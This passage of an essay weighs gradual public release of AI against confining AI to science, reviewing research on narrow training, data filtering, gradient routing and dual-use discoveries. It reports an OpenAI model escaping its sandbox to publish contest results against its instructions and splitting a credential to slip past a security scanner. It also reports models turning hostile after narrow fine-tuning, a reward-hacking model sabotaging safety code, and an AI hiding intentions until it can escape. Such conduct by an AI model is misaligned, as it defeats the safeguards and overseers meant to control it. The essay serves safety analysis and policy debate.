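Failures that appear only in use are the best evidence for gradual release. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test records contained that information, but doctors need the prediction before they prescribe.

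Wide use also exposes rare failures sooner. If a model does something alarming once in every million exchanges, the laboratory in the earlier example, with 20,000 exchanges a day, would see this about once every 50 days. The public product, with 4 billion exchanges a day, would produce about 4,000 cases daily. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise thinks aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He doubts that any engineering field has made its products safe mainly by thinking about safety.

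OpenAI had a similar experience with a model that works alone for long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees who used it found problems that the company's tests had missed:

- The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest rules told entrants to submit them on the public website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then made the public submission.
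- On another task, a security scanner blocked the model because it had detected a login credential. The model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running.

OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

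OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, but the deployment was internal and limited. A science-first laboratory could have found the same failures, because the model was doing research when it failed. Public release would add evidence on other questions, such as how ordinary people come to depend on a chatbot or how criminals use one.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to keeping AI in a few hands. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can remain in control without drastic measures. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast this with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

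Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the fact that an AI often lacks the context to determine whether a task is harmful. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is running a marketing campaign or stealing passwords. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a phishing attack whoever wrote the email. For biological weapons, they would likewise concentrate defenses on the stage when someone tries to buy the materials.

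Cyber defenders also need good AI. Google found security flaws more effectively after adding language models to its tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs to find bugs. Under a strict science-only rule, the people who maintain hospital software could not use the strongest models this way, while an attacker might steal one or train another. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations was a possible compromise, but a rule that allowed it would have to permit work on software that the whole economy uses.

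Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would fail badly. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If a model's weights leaked anyway, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

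They warn against labelling whole sectors, such as insurance, as high-risk, because tasks within a sector can differ more than the sectors themselves. An insurer could use AI to decide claims or merely to read scanned forms. This is a particular problem for domain restriction because science includes both classifying galaxies and making viruses more transmissible. A rule that simply permitted science would allow both, so regulators would still have to assess individual tasks.

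OpenAI makes a similar case for wide access. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. Altman and Pachocki also think a society is more resilient when power is widely shared than when it is concentrated. As an example of a defence, Altman gives medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, since very capable models may make it easier to create a new one. But these countermeasures would have to be ready before such a model reached someone who would misuse it, which is a reason to delay some releases.

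Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a conflict of this kind. Most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. Others, including openly released models and more competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously for now and be ready to change course. Competition policy can be changed later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

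### Sutskever's change of mind

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 with a plan close to keeping AI in the laboratory. SSI would build superintelligence without selling weaker products along the way. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked being insulated from the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI incrementally and in advance.

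His main reason was that people find powerful AI very hard to imagine, including most of those who build it. Reading an essay about what AI will do affects them much less than watching an AI do it. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would cooperate on safety, companies would become "much more paranoid", and governments and the public would want to act.

Much of this had happened by late 2026. However, a laboratory can show people what AI can do without selling it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed expectations even though the model that helped find it had not been released. A product reaches many more people than a theorem does, and they can test it on their own work, but a company can sell a product or publish a proof without releasing its strongest system.

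Sutskever also didn't think release was a complete answer. He said it would help to cap the power of the most powerful systems, but he didn't know how.

### Failures that leave no second chance

People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still correct the system. Car makers could improve their designs after crashes because each crash harmed a limited number of people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first superintelligence that escapes control to kill everyone. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

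A public product's many exchanges help expose rare failures, but they also make a rare disaster more likely. If one exchange in 10 billion led to an irreversible catastrophe, the laboratory, with 20,000 exchanges a day, would have about a 0.07% chance of causing one in a year. The public product, with 4 billion, would have about a 33% chance of causing one in a single day. The laboratory's risk per exchange might be higher because its staff would set longer and more powerful tasks, but it would have to be about 200,000 times higher to match the public product's daily risk.

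OpenAI's contest entry is a mild example of an irreversible failure. The company quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's new method, and they credited it in six successive record-breaking entries. Nobody was hurt, because the method only made training a small model more efficient. If a model published instructions for a pathogen, deleting the page would be just as ineffective.

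Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. A system that wanted to escape control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so years of harmless use might not reveal the danger. Repeated fixes can also leave only the failures that nobody notices, as Kumar and Garrabrant warned.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they mean that further research could show that the true risk is zero. They expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has done well on minor ones. For instance, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had told it to get them quickly, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that inspecting a model's internals and using other AIs can help developers detect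 it.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the first failure people can't recover from will resemble the last one they could. This is more likely if progress comes in a series of modest steps, as OpenAI believes, but its model got around the scanner, which shows that a more capable system can defeat a safeguard designed for weaker ones. OpenAI accepts a limit to learning by release. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

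### How the companies' positions moved

By September 2026, Amodei and Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company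 that broke the rules.

OpenAI still intends to build and release AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement containing the proposal, it calls building smarter AI imperative and values competition as a protection against concentrated power. But it now wants evidence of safety before some steps, whereas its earlier policy relied more on learning from use. It had allowed for this in 2025, when it said it might someday limit a risky model to trusted users, or release technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself, an approach very close to science-first use.

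Anthropic announced its pretraining delay and other restrictions the same day. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse, which is close to the resilience argument. He hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the standard at the top is still "woefully inadequate" and that the strategy also encourages others to race to superintelligence.

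OpenAI's proposed limits would restrict how capable an AI is, whatever its field, so they could stop a system that only did mathematics from becoming too powerful. A domain restriction would let that system become as capable as its developers could make it. But OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A STEM AI that had never read ordinary human writing would probably score badly and appear to be well within the limit, even if it could design machines that no human engineer could understand.

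## Does ability stay inside the domain?

The comparison between a science-only AI and one trained to drive red cars assumes that a system good enough for advanced science will also be good at many other things. Researchers can test this claim, and so far it holds up fairly well for models that first learn from human writing, as nearly all of the strongest ones do. Nobody has trained a model without that writing at close to the same scale, so it is still unclear whether the claim would hold for a real STEM AI.

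### Which systems made the advances

Specialised models had the early successes. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures determined in laboratories, along with large databases of protein sequences. AlphaGeometry relied even less on human work. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh and colleagues (2024) had a computer generate 100 million theorems with proofs, and trained a small language model on those alone. A conventional logic program worked through each problem, and when it got stuck, the model suggested an extra point or line. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as an average gold medallist. AlphaGeometry is probably the closest system yet to a STEM AI, but it works only on plane geometry.

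Google DeepMind's AlphaProof covers more of mathematics. It learned mainly by trying to prove about 80 million statements in Lean, which accepted or rejected each attempt. However, it began as a model trained on code and mathematical text, and a version of Gemini supplied the statements by translating problems from ordinary language into Lean. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal, though some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Gemini working entirely in English scored 35 within the contest's time limit, enough for gold.

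General-purpose models have made many of the best-known advances since then. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. It appears to be the same model that escaped its sandbox to enter a public contest, which would mean that one system could both do original geometry and get around computer security.

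The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that the speed can grow this way, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

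According to OpenAI, its staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

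Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by mathematicians. From OpenAI's account, the mathematicians' role looks more like managing a research team than doing the mathematics. Lean was used only at the end, when GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI sells to the public, took another 17 hours to write and check the formal version. AlphaProof, by contrast, learned from Lean's checks of its proofs during training.

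OpenAI doesn't say what the unreleased model was trained on or describe it as general-purpose. But the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Doing all this takes knowledge of much more than fluids.

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. A whole number can be split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If the system includes the square root of −5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be split further. Mathematicians use a finite set called the class group to measure the extent of this failure. In 1984, Cohen and Lenstra predicted how these groups vary across number systems.

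The new proof concerns systems built from the square root of a negative number. It shows that their class groups contain, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity. The identity is always one of these elements, and the total is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. An average of 2 therefore means that at most a quarter of these systems have any such elements besides the identity.

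Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, which coordinates many agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, discovered and developed the proof. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work and used a second mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. A Chinese report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), says that Pagano was the only human collaborator and that Cogentic wrote the Lean proofs from start to finish. Mathematicians had proved the matching result for third powers in 1971 but had been unable to prove it for fifth powers since.

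Cogentic can also work with less help. A week earlier, Google had released six papers that the system produced from problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved, according to the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. Their topics include factoring, graphs and game theory, which is the mathematics of strategic choice. Even a system that stayed within mathematics could therefore learn something about how rational opponents behave.

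These results show that general-purpose models can do frontier mathematics, but not that only such models can. AI companies put most of their money into general-purpose models because customers will pay for them, so narrow systems have never had comparable resources. Developers now usually make even supposedly specialised models by training a general model further on one task, as *On the creation of narrow AI* observes (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025).

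### What training on one subject does to the others

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested whether further training in mathematics affects a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion adjustable parameters, only on mathematics problems, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives some of the model's scores, in per cent.

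| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

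Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other ability in the table, although it barely changed how well the model followed instructions. Imitation narrowed the model in some ways, making it worse at programming and at following instructions, but it also raised the planning score from 11% to 69%. Planning is one of the abilities that would matter most if a system tried to escape control.

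The HaluEval score of 2.3% probably doesn't show a lost ability either. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score this far below half suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the expected form. A little retraining might fix that, so a low score alone is poor evidence that a model is narrow.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by imitation often lost some. Later papers report similar results. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or slightly improved general reasoning and coding in two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found less damage from reinforcement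 learning than from imitation, but only limited gains outside mathematics.

Some skills transfer between domains much more easily than others. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one subject (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles). Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 percentage points whichever subject the copy was trained on. But on a set of logic problems, the copy trained on logic reached 98%, while none of the others scored above 33%.

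Yang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. The model's pretraining data probably included a lot of mathematics but few logic problems of this kind, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use the mathematics it had learned. If they are right, much of what looks like transfer between subjects is the recovery of old knowledge. That would favor STEM AI, which would have no old knowledge of people to recover.

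Each question in GPQA, the science test, has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored only about 10%. Mathematics training raised this to 20%, still worse than guessing, so the model may have learned little science and only become better at giving a usable answer. Training on mathematics after science cut the science score from 38% to 25%, so training in one domain can weaken ability in another as well as improve it.

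In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model practised only constraint puzzles after pretraining. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can transfer a preference for looking at a problem's structure first, but still needs practice in the new subject to carry out the steps reliably.

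Social skills also transfer to mathematics. *MARO* (2026) reports that models trained in simulated societies of interacting agents became better at mathematics, and that more complex societies helped more. This is relevant to Garrabrant's worry that powerful reasoning of any sort may involve thinking about agents. It suggests that social and mathematical reasoning share some mechanisms, but not that training a model on mathematics would teach it to deal with people.

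A developer might try to avoid this problem by training a smaller model to learn only science from a general one. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's responses. Students trained only on coding or science questions still became better at mathematics, and even students trained on instruction-following prompts gained some of the teacher's mathematical ability. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. A student trained only on physics questions might therefore learn more than physics from a general-purpose teacher, although the experiment did not test whether it would learn about people.

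All of these models were trained on large amounts of human text before the experiments began. The results show that a company can't make a general-purpose model narrow just by training it on science at the end. They provide much less evidence about a model trained only on science from the start.

### When narrow training changes behaviour

Further training can also change how a model behaves, even in areas the training didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

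The change seems to have depended on what the training examples implied about the character of whoever was writing the code. When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same code but didn't become hostile elsewhere, so the flawed code alone did not cause the change.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity that, in ordinary text, had responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Training the model on a few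 hundred good examples largely restored its earlier behaviour.

Technical training can have this effect even when nobody chooses bad examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. When asked to work on code for safety research, the model tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Mathematics may be safer to train on in this respect, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a typical set of software tests.

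Good behaviour seems to spread less reliably. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. But models trained directly on cases like those in the test improved on the test and not in separate audits. Lindsey (December 2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

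The contrast is imperfect, because most of the answers from Betley's model were still acceptable. But a laboratory that uses a general-purpose model only for science can't assume that good behavior in conversation will carry over to a long research task, or that bad behavior learned in research will stay there.

These findings may favour a true STEM AI. If bad training brings out characters that a model has learned from human writing, a model trained without such writing should have no villain to imitate. It could still learn to cheat, but it would be less likely to develop a broadly hostile personality as a result. Nobody has tested this, since every experiment on emergent misalignment so far has used models trained on human text.

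### Leaving knowledge out of the training

The most direct way to make a model narrow is to remove unwanted subjects before it learns them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for a set of biology topics that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filter worked in two stages:

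1. A program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious keywords. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to need any further review.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged whether they really dealt with the unwanted topics. In one late stage of training, it cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version, which relied on keywords alone, removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities.

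The effect of the filtering was also fairly durable. It withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing topics, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. That is about 0.05% of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is still not much text in absolute terms. They expect that an attacker would find it harder to assemble good material than to get enough computing power.

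However, the filtered models still did well on questions about the missing knowledge when given a passage that contained the answer. A STEM AI that could reason well could presumably make similar use of a description of its operators if it got hold of one. Its developers would therefore have to control what it reads while working as well as what it reads in training.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other teams have removed toxic text from training data, and their models weren't reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Human modelling probably involves both facts and tendencies. A developer could withhold facts about a particular reviewer's weaknesses, but nearly everything people write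 shows something about how they think.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This gives a better trade-off between what the model loses and what it keeps, and it becomes more effective as models grow. But the filter selects tokens by subject, not by whether they teach a dangerous skill, so it is still somewhat imprecise.

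All this evidence comes from models trained on data with one small subject removed. Domain restriction would remove nearly everything except a few subjects. A model missing a small part of biology can still learn to reason from the rest of human writing, but no filtering experiment has shown how well a large model would reason if it were trained only on science.

### Confining an ability or cutting it away

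Gradient routing lets a developer train a network on every subject and remove one later. A network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. When the network trains on text marked as covering that subject, gradient routing directs the adjustments to a chosen part of the network, so most of what it learns about the subject should end up there. The developer then deletes that part. One training run could yield two models, a full one for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else.

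*Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 tokens linked to virology as markers. After deleting the chosen part, the researchers retrained the model on virology to see whether the knowledge came back. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than before on the hazardous material, compared with 0.032 on ordinary educational text. Assuming the usual units, it gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on the hazardous text and 3% less on the ordinary text. The method clearly affected the right material, but it only weakened the ability.

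It can also waste a lot of computation. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a model trained with the original method performed about as well as a model trained on filtered data had after a fifth of its training. The paper's own version of the technique better balances removing the targeted knowledge with keeping the rest. Models trained this way needed about seven times as many retraining steps to recover the removed knowledge as models treated with a standard unlearning method.

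Michaud and colleagues studied whether developers could cut a finished general model down to one skill. They first asked whether a network can learn some narrow skills without broader training. In their artificial task, a network had to determine whether 16 particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Some networks trained only on this problem, while others also trained on four easier versions with four digits each, whose answers could be combined to solve the full problem.

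Of the 40 networks with the broader training, 27 learned the hard problem, while none of the 40 with only the narrow training did, even after two billion examples. If science has a similar structure, a model might need to learn many simpler things before it could do research, and some of them might lie outside science. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't first need to be trained on a library of text. The easier problems in their experiment also belonged to the same subject as the hard one, so a STEM AI could get this kind of help from school mathematics.

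They then tried to specialize Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose language model, in the programming language Python. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to predicting Python code, removed those that contributed least and retrained what was left. This took less data than training a small Python model from scratch or by distillation. But removing neurons at random worked about as well once the remaining network was retrained. Python ability seems to be spread throughout the network, with no separate set of Python neurons that a developer could keep.

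Unwanted skills are presumably spread out too, which makes them hard to remove. In the artificial task, networks that Michaud and colleagues had pruned to one skill could often recover part of another after a little retraining. Pushing unneeded connections towards zero before pruning prevented this in the networks they tested. They showed that pruning can make a smaller model that specialises in Python, but they did not check what else their Python models could still do, so it is unclear whether those models were narrow.

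### Putting a limit on off-domain answers

A system can also have narrow outputs while the model inside it stays general. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde et al., 2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for this kind of narrowness. The developers first train a small guide model only on text from the permitted field. Without using the user's question, the guide gives each possible answer *y* a probability *G*(*y*), which is high for typical text in the field and extremely low for anything else.

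The main model then drafts an answer. The system releases the draft only if the main model's probability for it is no more than 2^(*kN*) times the guide's, where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *k* sets how strict the check is. If the draft fails, the main model tries again, and after *T* failures the system refuses to answer. Whatever the user types, therefore,

P(*y* | prompt) ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

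For example, suppose the guide gives a 20-token piece of political advice a probability of 2^−200. If *k* is 2 and *T* is 4, the chance that the system ever gives that answer to a particular prompt is at most 4 × 2^40 × 2^−200, or 2^−158, which is less than 1 in 10^47. This limit holds however the prompt is worded, because the guide doesn't read the prompt.

The guarantee covers only one exact answer at a time, but the same advice can be worded in a huge number of ways, and their probabilities add up. The guarantee is also weaker for short answers, because the guide is less likely to assign them a very low probability. It depends on whether text looks typical of the field, so a dangerous result written in ordinary scientific language could pass.

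For research, the main drawback is that a small guide trained on old science may assign a low probability to a new idea. The developers could raise *k* to let more unusual answers through, but this would also loosen the limit on off-domain answers. The method suits a medical help line better than a search for new theorems. It also removes nothing from the main model, so anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the check.

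### What would show that a scientific model is narrow

A convincing demonstration would need a model that matched the best general-purpose systems on unsolved research problems, for instance by proving the next case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Low scores on tests of persuasion or deception would not be enough to show that the model was narrow, because a model can fail a test by answering in the wrong format. Researchers would also have to try hard to draw out the missing abilities.

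The researchers could do this by comparing the scientific model with an untrained network of the same size. Suppose the untrained network needs 100 billion tokens of human text to reach a certain skill at predicting what people will do. If the scientific model needs 90 billion, its knowledge of science has given it only a small head start. If it needs 1 billion, it was already close to having the skill, and a thief or a careless operator could soon supply the missing text. The researchers should also test the model after giving it text about people to read, without retraining it, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed only a relevant passage to do well on questions about topics missing from their training data.

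Smaller experiments could give an earlier indication. At each of several model sizes, a laboratory could train one model only on science and another on everything, using equal computing power. If the science-only models kept pace in science as they grew, STEM AI would start to look much more promising on training competitiveness, which Hubinger leaves as an open question. If they fell further behind at each size, general knowledge would probably be contributing something to scientific ability that training on science alone cannot replace.

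Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities that such experiments would help distinguish. A model's intelligence may consist of many separate skills, in which case developers should be able to build a strong system with only the skills they want. Or it may come mostly from a single general method of solving problems. In that case, a model that was superb at science could probably learn about people quickly, even if its developers had carefully kept that knowledge out of its training.

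## Are scientific results themselves safe?

A system that could do only science would still make discoveries that people would use. By late 2026, this had become a practical problem even in mathematics, the field closest to being remote. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in encryption people rely on every day, and both companies were keeping the details secret.

### Why finding truths could be dangerous

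Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people pay too much attention to whether superintelligent AI will obey them and too little to how much power it will give whoever uses it. He continued the argument in *Which Future?* (2026). Neither essay is about domain restriction, but the argument needs only one more step, the last one below, to apply to it:

1. The better people understand nature, the more they can do with it, both good and bad.
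2. Nature may allow some cheap and simple way of causing a catastrophe that nobody has found yet.
3. An AI that was far better than people at finding truths would find such dangers sooner, along with the useful discoveries its operators wanted.
4. Safeguards on one AI would not contain the danger for long, because other people would build an AI without them.
5. Society's defences improve more slowly than such an AI would make discoveries.
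6. Therefore, AI could lead to a catastrophe without ever escaping human control.
7. Confining AI to science would not remove this danger, because making discoveries would be its job.

Nielsen's main example of dual-use understanding is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how people could have had the benefits without the weapons. He concedes that this is a rule of thumb, and that only experience can show whether deeper understanding does more good than harm.

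Nobody knows whether a cheap and simple route to catastrophe exists. The idea that one might is the basis of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2019. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Bostrom's description of this condition, which has three parts:

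- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. If a weapon requires a national programme, perhaps ten governments can build it, and they can deter one another. If 10 million people could build it and one in a million wanted to use it, there would be ten people to stop, and nobody would know who they were. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but Nielsen points out that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity.

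Scientists can also miss a danger in something they are studying closely. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

Nielsen now thinks it is more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 no country could have threatened human survival. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, at enormous expense. He believes bioengineering is now bringing large-scale destruction within reach of much smaller groups.

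The natural reply is that knowledge alone is rarely enough to kill anyone. Governments can control dangerous materials, companies can refuse suspicious orders, and scientists can decide not to publish. Nielsen calls a version of this the best sceptical response to his argument, and nuclear history partly supports it. In a 1974 book, the American weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted that there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, because the nuclear material is hard to get.

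Scientists sometimes restrain themselves too. Some had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. When they realised that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, many publicly abandoned the work and explained why.

Nielsen expects institutions to keep handling most new dangers, but only if they arrive slowly enough. He uses fire to show how expensive a defence can be. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer building materials, inspections and alarms, none of which makes matches any safer. These defences took generations to build up, whereas a very capable AI might reveal several new dangers in a year.

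The reply works best when a harmful discovery requires something scarce, such as plutonium, and worst when it requires only a computer, so the strength of Nielsen's argument depends on the field.

### From a logic problem to encryption

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes 2^*n* attempts. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but under the hypothesis, the worst-case time for any method must still grow exponentially.

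An internal Claude model had found the core of another refutation ten days earlier, with no human input. Anthropic published it as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The notation means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If the exponent were, for example, *n* divided by its base-2 logarithm, a problem with a million variables could take about 2^50,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, which is far fewer but still too many to be practical.

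The refutation therefore had no direct practical effect, although many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and no longer support their conclusions. OpenAI published the refutation openly with a Lean proof. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

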